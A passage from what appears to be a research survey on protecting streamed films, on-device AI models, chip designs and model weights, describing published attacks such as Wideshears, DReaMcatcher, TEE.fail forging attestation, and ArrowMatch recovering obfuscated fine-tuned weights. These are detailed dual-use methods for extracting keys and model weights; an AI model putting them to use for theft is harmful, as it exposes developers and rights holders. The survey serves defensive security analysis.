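| Roudot and Sabt, 2026 | Module's output | Decrypted film | Ability to observe the output |

Half of these attacks would have worked even against a perfect white-box cipher. Replacing the cipher after each break would have left the memory, the protocol and the output as exposed as before.

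A service can also leave content unprotected by mistake. Patat and colleagues found that Netflix encrypted its video but not its audio, and protected only the audio's download addresses. Anyone with an address could download the audio without an account for about 12 hours. Netflix had not realised this. The six other apps they checked all encrypted their audio.

Attacking the white-box cipher directly was sometimes no harder than bypassing it. Buchanan's attack on the cipher took a few evenings, the shortest time anyone reported. Security Explorations spent most of its time understanding the obfuscated system, and the white-box attack then added little work, so obfuscation may have delayed the company more than the cipher did.

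Buchanan (2024), in *MPEG-CENC*, ranked the common ways of copying a protected stream roughly from easiest to hardest. He ranked copying the decrypted but still compressed video as easier than extracting content keys, and extracting the module's own secrets as hardest. He gave no measurements, but he had broken such a module. He explained that attackers still try the hardest method because once it works, they can repeat it for any title their account is allowed to watch.

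The public record probably leaves out many successful attacks. Until October 2018, American copyright law gave little protection to researchers who reverse engineered DRM, and pirates have no reason to publish a method that still works. Buchanan inferred from the exact copies of streamed films in circulation that many methods remain secret.

### Why services keep a weak level

Streaming services still support L3 because many customers have nothing better. Browsers run on all kinds of PCs, and cheap phones and televisions may lack protected hardware. But services send L3 devices less valuable material. Patat and colleagues put the limit below high definition, while Threatpost describes L3 as mainly for 720p and below. After Hadad's break, Google stressed that the weakness did not affect the higher levels, which carry more of the high-definition content.

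L3's defenders argue that it is worth keeping as long as it brings in more money than its leaks cost. Suppose a service has 100,000 subscribers who can only use L3 and each pay €10 a month. If it drops L3 and they all leave, it loses €12 million a year. The cost of keeping L3 is only the extra piracy it causes. If pirates already have a better copy from another source, a low-resolution copy adds almost no piracy. Buchanan notes that the most demanding collectors usually prefer copies from physical discs.

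This argument is reasonable for films that are already widely available, but weaker for a new release that has not leaked elsewhere, because some viewers will accept a poor picture to see it early. Security Explorations also points out that a subscription in Poland costs an attacker only €10 to €15 a month, and that one dishonest subscriber is enough to leak a film that may have earned close to a billion in cinemas.

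A service also has to enforce the resolution limit through its keys. If it encrypts the low-resolution and high-resolution files under the same content key, an attacker who breaks L3 can decrypt both. Hiding the high-resolution file is not a reliable alternative. Security Explorations found that some providers let anyone download their encrypted files, so the content key was the only protection.

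Canal+ Online sent films in 1080p (full high definition) to Windows PCs whose PlayReady DRM ran only in software. Owners of PCs with hardware-backed DRM could switch it off, and none of the services tested required it. Requiring it would have shut out many customers, because the lab put Windows 10's market share at 69% in March 2024 and many of those PCs lacked the hardware. But by sending them full-quality films, Canal+ Online gave up the main safeguard for weak DRM, which is to use it only for less valuable content, such as lower-resolution video.

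A model developer could follow the same principle by installing only small, less valuable models on devices without protected hardware. This does not help when a partner needs the developer's best model.

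## Hardware-backed protection and the points where plaintext leaves it

Streaming services rely on protected hardware for films they consider too valuable for software-only DRM. The device's owner can still run, pause and alter most of its software, but can't read the part of the chip where decryption happens. The owner therefore loses much of the access that defines the white-box setting.

### Isolation and attestation

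A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides the isolation. Many phones use TrustZone, from the chip company Arm. Zhao's *Wideshears* explains that a TrustZone processor switches between two states. In the secure state, it can reach all of the device's memory. In the non-secure state, where Android runs, it can't reach the memory reserved for the TEE. Android can send the TEE a command with data and receive a result, but even administrator rights on Android don't give access to the TEE's memory.

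A licence server must also verify that it is communicating with a real TEE and not a program imitating one, which it does through remote attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. It releases its keys only if both checks pass, and encrypts them so that only that TEE can decrypt them.

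A white-box program has to contain its secret when the vendor ships it, whereas the software in a TEE can be public because the secret arrives after the attestation check. The weak point is the signing key, because anyone who extracts a genuine one can sign false statements about any machine.

### Playing a film under Widevine L1 and PlayReady SL3000

Widevine L1 uses the same key ladder as L3 but moves the sensitive steps into the TEE. Rafi and colleagues describe the parts involved, which work together roughly as follows:

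1. **Start-up.** The phone's bootloader checks signatures on the operating system, on Widevine's components in the TEE, and on the components that carry the decrypted video.
2. **Licence.** The streaming app forwards an encrypted licence request to the server and returns the encrypted reply. It can't read the keys inside.
3. **Keys.** A module called OEMCrypto, running in the TEE, extracts the content key from the licence. The keybox at the top of the ladder is encrypted under another key, which the factory installed and which is unique to the device.
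4. **Decryption.** OEMCrypto decrypts the film inside the TEE.
5. **Display.** The pictures travel to the screen over a protected path that ordinary programs can't read.

Google writes OEMCrypto for L3, but each chip maker writes its own version for L1. L1's security therefore depends on the chip maker's code as well as Widevine's design.

On a Windows PC, the TEE for PlayReady SL3000 can be part of the graphics processor (GPU). *Now Playing in Plaintext* (Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the licence server receives evidence about the PC's drivers and the state of the TEE's software. The server then encrypts the content keys with the TEE's public key. This public key also identifies the device, and the owner can change it only by replacing the GPU.

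Each PlayReady licence also sets a minimum security level, so a service can withhold its highest-quality copies from software-only players. According to Jauch's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows*, Chrome recently gained SL3000 support, in version 142, but only on Windows 11 PCs with a suitable processor and GPU.

### Wideshears: a missing check in the trusted code

A TEE prevents Android from reading its memory, but it must accept commands from Android to play a film. At Black Hat Asia in 2021, Qi Zhao of the security group 360 Alpha Lab showed how one such command could be used to break Widevine L1 on a Google Pixel 4 XL, which used Qualcomm's version of TrustZone.

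A protected video can contain both encrypted and unencrypted stretches, so the command to decrypt a segment lists each stretch's length, its starting position and whether it needs decrypting. The trusted program copies the unencrypted stretches from an input area to an output area.

The program checked the length of each stretch but not its starting position. Suppose the input and output areas each hold 1,000 bytes and the command asks for a one-byte copy at position 5,000. The length passes the check, so the program reads a byte about 4,000 bytes past the end of the input area and writes it equally far past the end of the output area. It does this with the TEE's access rights, which Android lacks.

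This was not yet enough to steal a key, because the source and destination of each copy moved together and Zhao did not know where the trusted program was in memory. He used another flaw to learn the addresses. He could then read and alter the program's memory and extract data from the TEE's protected storage. Rafi and colleagues report that he recovered the Widevine keybox, and with it the phone's root key.

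The attack exploited an ordinary programming mistake, but it needed the permissions of Android's own media and Widevine services, which an ordinary app does not have. It was also hard to develop, because the code was closed, Qualcomm's TEE offered almost no way to observe a running program, and an error code was often the only feedback. Zhao could crash the trusted program within ten minutes by altering a command during playback, but he needed days to trigger the flaw at will. Isolation slowed his analysis much as obfuscation slows the analysis of software-only DRM.

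A vendor can fix such a mistake with an update. The update does not make an extracted root key secret again, so services would still have to revoke the affected device.

### DReaMcatcher: copying the sound after decryption

DReaMcatcher, a program by Ruytenberg and his colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, copies decrypted audio on its way to the PC's sound device, without attacking the keys or the TEE. The audio has to be readable by then because the sound device can't decrypt it.

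DReaMcatcher uses a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to memory and devices. The sound driver puts audio into memory buffers and writes to the sound device's control registers to manage playback. The hypervisor blocks access to those registers, so each attempt pauses the driver while the hypervisor copies the audio buffer. The hypervisor then assembles the copies into an uncompressed sound file.

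Attestation does not prevent this attack, because it covers the drivers and the TEE's software, which the attack does not change. The attacker needs no special equipment, only full control of the PC, which its owner has.

The researchers report success in eight tests on Netflix, Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max and Apple TV+. They list hardware-backed DRM for only two Netflix tests, one with SL3000 in Microsoft's Edge browser and one with Widevine L1 in Chrome. The Chrome label is hard to reconcile with Jauch's report that Chrome on Windows got hardware-backed playback by adding PlayReady. The Edge result shows that the method works against SL3000 audio, but the claim that it affects all major services rests mostly on tests against weaker DRM.

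DReaMcatcher recovers only audio. The video stays protected between the GPU and the monitor because HDCP encrypts it on the HDMI cable. For a music service, however, the audio is the whole product. The attacker gets no content key and has to play each title to copy it, whereas a stolen root key like Zhao's can unlock many titles away from the device.

Ruytenberg and colleagues considered several defences, all with serious drawbacks:

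| Defence | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Send audio only through HDCP-protected outputs | Most speakers and headphones would stop working |
| Extend the encrypted path or attestation to the sound device | Every such device already on the market would become obsolete |
| Decrypt in a protected virtual machine | Most consumer PCs lack the necessary processor |
| Detect hypervisors and debugging tools | Skilled attackers can get around the detection |

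They disclosed the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in June 2026. Roudot and Sabt likewise captured decrypted audio and video from software-only Widevine. Moving decryption into hardware prevented this for Netflix's video but not for its audio.

The researchers say that neither L1 nor SL3000 had any known vulnerabilities before their work. Wideshears contradicts this for L1, at least on phones. A 2025 talk at the security conference Recon also covered failures on a smart TV that used TrustZone and in Intel's protected video path. It suggested that hardware DRM keys may be easier to get than expected. The SL3000 certificates that appeared on GitHub in 2025 also cast doubt on the researchers' description. It may still be accurate if it means only that nobody had published an unpatched flaw in the PC versions the researchers tested.

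### Releasing model weights only to attested hardware

Confidential computing applies the same approach to servers. A model developer can release the key to its weights only after a server has proved that it is running approved software in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security firm and the developer of the Claude models, sets out a design in which neither the host's administrators nor its operating system can read the weights:

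1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them on the host. A key broker holds the decryption key.
2. The host starts an enclave, a program in a TEE that can load and run a model.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation.
4. The key broker checks the signature and the measurement. It then encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
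5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The signed statement includes the enclave's public key because the host carries all the enclave's messages. If the statement omitted this key, a dishonest host could forward a genuine attestation alongside its own public key, and the broker would send the host the key that decrypts the weights.

The enclave program contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect it. If the build is reproducible, each party can compile the source code and check that the result matches the running program.

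Choosing where to run the key broker is harder. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. Running the broker on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build and secure it. The top two of RAND's five security levels require the key to stay inside a TEE, so the broker must run in one too.

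The broker also has to stop accepting enclave programs with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker can start an old, vulnerable version, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. Streaming services took the same risk when they kept issuing licences to phones with outdated Widevine software.

Large models run on GPUs or other accelerators, so the protection has to extend to those chips. The Nvidia H100 has its own trusted execution environment (TEE). In one arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the weights' key, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the weights are safe only if both TEEs are secure. The system can also attach an accelerator that has no TEE to the main processor's TEE, but the data then travels between the chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic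 warn that this approach is not fully secure.

Data from the TEE stays encrypted in the server's main memory. In the native accelerator design, the weights are in plaintext in the accelerator's private memory, and access controls keep other software out. The design does not address the links between accelerators, although the largest models need more than one. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, far more than one accelerator can hold.

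A model enclave also contains much more code than a film decoder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel and the machine-learning library PyTorch among the components whose flaws could expose the weights. They also warn about mistakes in how an enclave reads its input, the kind of mistake Zhao found in Qualcomm's TEE.

### How cheap equipment defeated encrypted memory

Three attacks on server TEEs, reported in October 2025, used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap cost about $1,000, and Battering RAM cost less than $50 (Keysight, 2025). TEE.fail, from the WireTap team, then extended that work to newer DDR5 memory.

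The attacks target three products. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Less than $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; false attestation for SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | A key for forging SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from inside SEV-SNP |

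All three need physical access to the server. An interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption on these servers is deterministic. Writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker who learns what one result stands for can recognise that value if it is written there again. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that SGX on earlier PCs did not have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger scheme so that it could protect up to one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

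TEE.fail uses repeated values to recover a key while the processor makes an ECDSA signature:

1. The signing program begins by filling a table in memory, with one entry for every possible value of a short group of bits. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry.
2. The program goes through the signature's one-time secret k, group by group, and looks up the entry for each.
3. The attacker matches each encrypted lookup to the recorded list, which reveals that group of bits.

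With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit secret. The ECDSA signature equation from the WhibOx contests then gives the private key d directly:

d = (s·k − h)/r

The method needs only one signature. The researchers applied it to the key Intel uses to vouch for a machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it fully trusted. The researchers could then sign attestations for software running outside any TEE, on any processor.

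The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 channels, and the equipment could monitor only one, so the researchers modified the kernel to place the relevant data on that channel. A partner that runs its own servers has both the physical access and the administrator rights.

Battering RAM changes the traffic instead of only recording it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer behaves normally during the server's start-up checks and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy, because the memory encryption doesn't check whether data has been altered (integrity) or is out of date (freshness). According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs only brief physical access. The researchers behind the attack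 suggested that the attacker could be a rogue cloud employee or data centre technician, or someone who tampers with memory modules before delivery.

Some related attacks need no interposer. A dissertation by Wilke shows that an attacker can learn about encrypted data by watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights in this general way. AMD's newest processors hide a protected virtual machine's encrypted data from the host's software. TEE.fail got around this defence by reading the data from the memory bus.

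### What forged attestation means for accelerators

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any TEE protection. They combined a forged Intel attestation with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. They do not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. This worked because the check relied on the processor's attestation to show that the GPU was in the same machine.

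They did not steal a model this way. But in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key broker releases the weights' key based on an attestation. If the broker accepts a processor whose attestation an attacker can forge, the attacker could insert their own public key and receive a key that decrypts the weights. The encrypted memory and the accelerator's TEE would then not protect the weights, because the attacker could decrypt the file on an ordinary computer.

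Systems that share one secret between sites are especially exposed. Researchers extracted a private key from an SGX enclave on Secret Network, a blockchain designed to keep its computations private. That key gave them a master key that all the network's validators shared, so a single dishonest operator could cause a class break and expose the whole network's data.

### Why the vendors will not treat this as a flaw

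Intel and AMD do not claim to stop these attacks. Responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel stated that attacks with a physical interposer are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the newer attack does not change that position. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a processor update cannot replace the encryption method in current chips, so the weakness is likely to last as long as the hardware stays in use.

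This position is defensible for a public cloud, because the cloud provider guards the building and the TEE protects each customer from other customers and network intruders. Vendors and users had also assumed that physical attacks required an expensive laboratory. Earlier researchers put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

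The vendors' position leaves a gap when the TEE is supposed to protect against the machine's operator. One intended use of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is to let a developer install a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks and forged attestation as risks, but note that some such risks may fall outside the threat model. They also cite RAND's requirement that TEEs for its top two security levels protect against physical attacks. The Intel and AMD servers in these experiments did not meet that requirement.

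Since the disclosure, some services have begun checking where a processor is located or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. This restores some protection if the developer trusts whoever controls the building, but it does not stop a partner's technician from installing an interposer in an approved server.

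## Commercial encryption of AI models and chip designs

Many companies that supply AI models for phones or license chip designs also ship them as encrypted files, which software on the customer's machine decrypts. Chip designs are the closer precedent for weights sent to a model partner because they go to professional customers under contract, whereas a phone model has to be protected from the phone's owner.

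### What model-protection tools do

App developers often buy a finished model instead of training one. SenseTime and Megvii, which sells under the name Face++, offer software kits with models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined how Android apps protect such models. A more recent survey of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, covers newer methods. Developers can combine four measures:

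1. They encrypt the model file, so the app package contains no readable weights.
2. They obscure the file's format. Tencent's framework NCNN can strip out readable text, and Xiaomi's Mace can turn a model into C++ program code.
3. They decrypt the model only when the app loads it. Some commercial kits first check that the app has a valid licence.
4. They run selected layers in a TEE and the rest on the ordinary processor or GPU.

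With the first three measures, the decrypted model still sits in ordinary memory while the app uses it.

### How many apps encrypted their models

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained a model. To detect encryption, they measured each model file's entropy, which indicates how random its bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones close to 8. Compressed files also have high entropy, so the researchers excluded those by file type.

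Of the 1,468 apps in the study, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could copy the models out of the app package. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with a model encrypted it, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store. Of the 6,522 individual models, 4,254 had no protection, which is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

### How many encrypted models the researchers extracted

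The paper also reports that the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. That percentage applies to far fewer apps than it suggests:

| Group | Apps |
|---|---|
| Contained a model | 1,468 |
| Encrypted their models | 866 |
| Researchers tried to extract a model | 82 |
| Researchers got the model to run | 29 |
| Researchers extracted a model | 18 |

Eighteen out of 29 is 62%, not 66%, and 18 out of all 82 apps is 22%. In most of the other attempts, the researchers never tested the encryption because they could not get the app to load its model. Some loan apps, for example, required a local phone number or bank account. Neither percentage applies to all 866 apps, because the researchers picked the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models.

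The researchers ran each app on their own phone and usually copied the model from memory just before the app released that memory. This worked for 12 of the 15 models the paper describes in detail, because the apps had not erased the decrypted model first. The same mistake exposed the Widevine root key on the Nexus 5. The researchers allowed two hours per app and used deliberately basic tools, so a more determined attacker might have extracted some of the 11 models they missed.

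A few developers had added further protection:

- An app using text-recognition software from the company Anyline encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. The standard method failed, but the researchers found the decrypted models in a copy of the app's memory.
- A loan app encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted the archive again. Both layers had to come off before the app could use a model.
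- A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the description of the inputs it expected. The researchers recovered this when the app decrypted it.

Apps also shared models, so the 18 successful extractions exposed models used in 347 apps, about 40% of those that used encryption. One SenseTime model, which checks that a camera is seeing a live person, appeared in 81 apps, and an attacker only had to extract it from whichever app was easiest to attack.

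Some attackers may not need the weights. Developers often shipped their licence file unprotected inside the app, so others could copy it and use the vendor's software, which is a form of code lifting. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and considered this a sign of illegal use. Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline, and could not count the devices using it.

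The researchers contacted 12 vendors, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised how damaging a leak could be. A third was waiting for hardware that could protect models securely. A fourth expected that malicious users might eventually obtain some model data, but not in a form they could use in practice. The fifth, whose encrypted models the researchers had extracted, began work on stronger protection.

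Later tools such as DeMistify, described by Huang and colleagues, automated more of the process. DeMistify finds the parts of an app that prepare and run its model, then extracts and reuses them with the model. Huang and colleagues caution that stealing a model remains "far from trivial" when a developer uses custom encryption and an unusual framework. Encryption may therefore still stop people who rely on a ready-made tool.

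### Two studies of unencrypted models

Two recent studies of models from Google and Apple show how often companies skip encryption, but they do not test how well it works.

SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, lets Google Messages blur images that appear to contain nudity. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found that its model was an ordinary file in a standard format, recognisable by a four-letter marker near the beginning.

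The file stored the weights as 8-bit integers to save space. This process, called quantization, can look like a form of concealment, but the file also contains the numbers needed to reverse it. If s is the scale and z the offset, a stored integer q stands for a weight of roughly

w ≈ s(q − z)

For example, with a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 10, a stored value of 60 represents a weight of about 1. The researchers rebuilt the model this way and used it to calculate small changes to images that made the model misclassify the images.

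They argued that encryption would not have protected the model. Most of the software that runs models on phones is open source, so someone with full control of a phone can find the function that loads the model and copy what it receives. Sun and colleagues' results make this plausible, but the SafetyCore experiment did not test it.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined models that Apple ships in its operating systems. They collected 1,137 files in Core ML, Apple's model format, and related formats, and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them (32%). The total includes copies of the same model from different devices, so there are fewer distinct models than files.

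The other 769 files were not necessarily encrypted. The test checked for particular ways of storing weights, such as 32-bit numbers, so it could miss a readable file in another format. It could also overcount readable weights. In 43 of the 281 blocks of data that the researchers classed as readable 32-bit weights, every sampled number was the same, so those blocks may have contained only filler. These 43 blocks made up more than half of that data by size.

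Apple may have had little reason to encrypt these models, which are for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging. The researchers reported a crash and two leaks of internal information to Apple, which replied that none of the three issues crossed a security boundary. None of the reports was about the readable weights.

### Compiling a model into program code

A developer can also avoid shipping a recognisable model file by using a deep learning compiler, which turns the model into an executable program and its layers into machine code. Developers usually do this for speed, but the result is also harder to read.

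*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reverses this process. The tool uses a language model to identify what each function in the program does, such as adding two blocks of numbers or taking a maximum. It then runs the program and monitors memory to recover the weights and the order of the layers.

This is easier with neural networks than with most software. An ordinary program may run only a small part of its code for any given input, so an analyst has to find inputs that trigger the rest. According to Li and colleagues, a network of this kind runs completely on any input of the right shape.

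The researchers tested the tool on 96 programs that two standard compilers had produced from 12 common models. It recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs that had not been quantized. From the eight quantized programs it recovered only approximations, whose first answer was correct 72% of the time on average. The results show that compiling a model does not hide it for long. The researchers did not test code that a vendor had deliberately obfuscated, so the results don't show how much protection obfuscation would add.

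### Keeping part of a model in protected hardware

A TEE could keep the whole model out of ordinary memory, but on a phone this is usually too slow because the TEE cannot easily use the GPU. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with a model used the GPU to speed it up.

Some designs therefore keep a small part of the model in the TEE, while the GPU does most of the calculation with weights that the developer has obfuscated. The TEE then corrects the results. The obfuscation has to be simple, because the TEE must undo its effect quickly each time. For example, if the developer has multiplied a row of weights by 3, the result from that row is three times too large, and the TEE divides it by 3. The developer can also shuffle the rows, in which case the TEE puts the results back in order.

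Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack on designs of this kind for language models. It works on models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, from a publicly available model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker can compare the obfuscated weights with the public ones.

The comparison uses the direction of each row of weights, treating the row as an arrow. Multiplying a row by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction. Suppose two rows of the public model are (3, 4) and (12, −5). Fine-tuning changes the first to (3.3, 3.8), and the developer then multiplies it by 3 and moves it to another position. The attacker sees (9.9, 11.4) without knowing which row it came from.

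The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the obfuscated row, it is 0.997 with the first public row and 0.31 with the second, so the attacker matches it to the first. The obfuscated row is about 3.02 times as long as the first public row, and dividing it by 3.02 gives (3.28, 3.78), which is close to the private weights. Real rows contain thousands of numbers, and unrelated rows that large are usually almost at right angles, so the correct match stands out more clearly.

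An attacker would not have this reference if the developer had trained the model from scratch and never published a version of it. But many companies build on public models, and their only secret is the small difference that fine-tuning made.

In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the proposed defences addressed model theft, compared with a quarter of the attacks. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existing defences offer only partial protection and significantly reduce speed or ease of use.

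### How IEEE 1735 protects chip designs

A modern chip can contain hundreds of ready-made circuit designs from other companies, called IP cores (short for "intellectual property"). The company building the chip combines them using design software from vendors such as Cadence or Siemens. The software has to read each core to simulate it or fit it into the chip.

The authors of these cores want customers to use them without being able to read or copy them. In 2015 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 1735-2014, which explicitly treats the customer as a possible attacker. Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021), in *How Not to Protect Your IP*, describe how it works:

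1. The author encrypts the core under a random session key, using AES.
2. The author encrypts the session key separately for each supported design tool, using that tool's public key, and puts all the copies in the file.
3. The customer's tool recovers the session key with a private key built into the software.
4. The tool decrypts the core into memory and works on it.

The private key serves as the root key and the session key as the content key. The standard recommends one private key per product, so all customers of a tool have the same key. A file also contains a copy of the session key for each supported tool, much as a DVD held a copy of the disc key for each player key. An attacker can therefore target the tool that protects its private key least.

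### Thirteen private keys from six tools

Speith and colleagues extracted every private key they looked for in six leading tools. They withheld their results on a seventh.

| Tool | Protection of the private key | Keys | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Quartus Prime | Almost none | 1 | 1 hour |
| Cadence Xcelium | None | 2 | 1 hour |
| Lattice Radiant | None | 1 | 3 hours |
| Siemens ModelSim | White-box cryptography | 3 | 3 days |
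| Microsemi Libero SoC | Obfuscation, anti-debugging and a simple white-box scheme | 1 | 1 week |
| Xilinx Vivado | Obfuscation, anti-debugging and white-box cryptography | 5 | 2 weeks |

Finding the unprotected keys took little skill, and for some tools the attack took less time than installing the software. Cadence's tool stored its keys in readable form, and Intel's stored its key as two sets of bytes that the program combined with XOR. Lattice's tool passed its key to a common encryption library, where the researchers read it.

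Most protected cores support at least one of these tools, so the researchers could decrypt almost all the industry's protected cores. They could also alter a core, for instance by hiding a malicious circuit in it, and encrypt it again.

The team was a master's student with eight years' experience analysing programs, a doctoral student in hardware security and, for the white-box schemes, a cryptographer with 25 years' experience. A large chip company could easily assemble such a team. The study reports no case of a customer stealing a design this way.

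### How the three white-box schemes failed

All three schemes protected a private key for RSA, a public-key cipher. RSA decrypts a number c by raising it to a secret power d and taking the remainder after division by a public number N. N is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who learns the primes can calculate d.

Microsemi's tool stored its secret power in four parts, which the program combined as follows:

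d₁·d₂ + d₃·2³² + d₄ = d + k(p − 1)(q − 1)

Adding a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to d does not change the decryption result, so the combined number works as a private key. The researchers watched the program use the four parts and combined them the same way. Microsemi had also planted a decoy key in memory, and the researchers recognised it as false only after asking the company.

Siemens used a faster form of RSA that decrypts separately for the primes p and q and then combines the results. Combining them requires a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p and 0 when divided by q. This number reveals q, because q is its largest common factor with N, the product of p and q. If p is 5 and q is 7, for example, the number is 21, and its largest common factor with 35 is 7. Siemens split the number into three parts, but the program contained all three and the formula for combining them.

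The more sophisticated Xilinx scheme divided d into groups of five bits, each with a value from 0 to 31, and replaced each value according to a secret relabelling. There are more than 2^117 possible relabellings, too many to try. During decryption, the program calculated the powers c⁰ to c³¹ in the relabelled order and multiplied each by a secret constant to disguise it.

The researchers needed only two chosen inputs to undo this. If c is 1, every power is also 1, so the table contains only the secret constants. If c is 2, dividing each entry by its constant leaves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the relabelled order, so an entry of 8, or 2³, must stand for the value 3. Once the researchers understood the scheme, they could extract a key within seconds. As with the 2004 attack on white-box AES, the number of possible secrets did not measure the work an attacker would need.

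Speith and colleagues finished their work on Xilinx in August 2020. Two months later, Hadad published his attack on Widevine in Chrome, and Speith's team confirmed that Widevine used the same white-box scheme as Xilinx. They inferred that Xilinx and Google, which owns Widevine, had bought the scheme from an outside supplier. A flaw in such a product can therefore expose both chip designs and streamed films, even though neither company made the mistake.

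Obfuscation delayed the researchers more than white-box cryptography did. The two tools with obfuscated code took them one and two weeks, while Siemens's white-box scheme without obfuscation took three days. They got past most of the anti-debugging measures with publicly available tools.

### How the vendors and the IEEE responded

The researchers informed the vendors at least three months before publication. All six acknowledged the findings and had either improved their tools or were working on improvements. Several also publicly advised customers on how to better protect their designs.

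The IEEE declined several offers to discuss the attacks and insisted that IEEE 1735 was a "recommended practice", not a standard. The document calls hacking a tool "an implementation issue" for its vendor and advises vendors to forbid reverse engineering in their contracts. When other researchers found weaknesses in IEEE 1735's use of encryption in 2017, the IEEE advised companies to secure their supply chains and sign agreements with users, but left the document unchanged.

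A contract gives an honest customer a reason not to look for the key, but it is unlikely to stop someone prepared to steal a design, which is already illegal. The tool vendors also had limited reason to spend money on protection. Few of them license designs of their own, so most of the loss from a stolen key would fall on other companies.

Even if the keys were better protected, the decrypted design would still be in the tool's memory. Running the entire tool in a TEE would address this, but Speith and colleagues considered it too slow. The customer also ends up with a finished chip layout or configuration file, from which a skilled engineer can work out the design.

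One proposal is to keep the design on a trusted server and let customers work on it remotely. This would stop customers from reading the core directly, but they would still receive the finished layout. It would also exclude military and critical-infrastructure customers who must do all their design work on their own premises, on machines with no network connection.

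## Protection as delay: how long secrets lasted and what the time was worth

Many vendors aim only to make extraction cost more than it yields, or to keep a secret until it has lost most of its value. A protection can meet this goal even if someone eventually breaks it. The white-box industry applies the same reasoning when it calls a version "secure" if it survives a set number of days.

### A simple model of delay

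Let D be the owner's loss if an attacker breaks the protection on release day, T the time until the break, and h the time in which the remaining loss halves. Then

loss = D × 2^(−T/h)

and protection that lasts until T saves D × (1 − 2^(−T/h)). It is worth buying if this saving exceeds its cost, including licence fees and the customers it drives away.

Suppose a game would earn €50 million in its first twelve weeks. A pirated copy on release day would cost the publisher 20% of that, or €10 million, and the loss halves for every three weeks the copy is delayed. Protection that lasts six weeks cuts the loss to €2.5million, saving €7.5 million. If the protection costs €1 million, it pays for itself in a little over three days. By week 24, another week of protection saves about €8,000.

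Now suppose a developer ships a model to a partner and would lose €40 million in sales if a competitor obtained the weights on the first day. Newer models appear every few months, so the loss halves for every four months the competitor is delayed. Protection that lasts four months saves €20 million, and protection that lasts a year saves €35 million. The developer needs eight months of protection to avoid three quarters of the loss, compared with six weeks for the game publisher.

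This estimate assumes that all the harm fades as newer models appear. If €15 million of the €40 million comes from misuse that stays possible indefinitely, a theft after a year costs about €18 million instead of €5 million. Delay reduces only the part of the loss that fades, and the developer cannot recall stolen weights.

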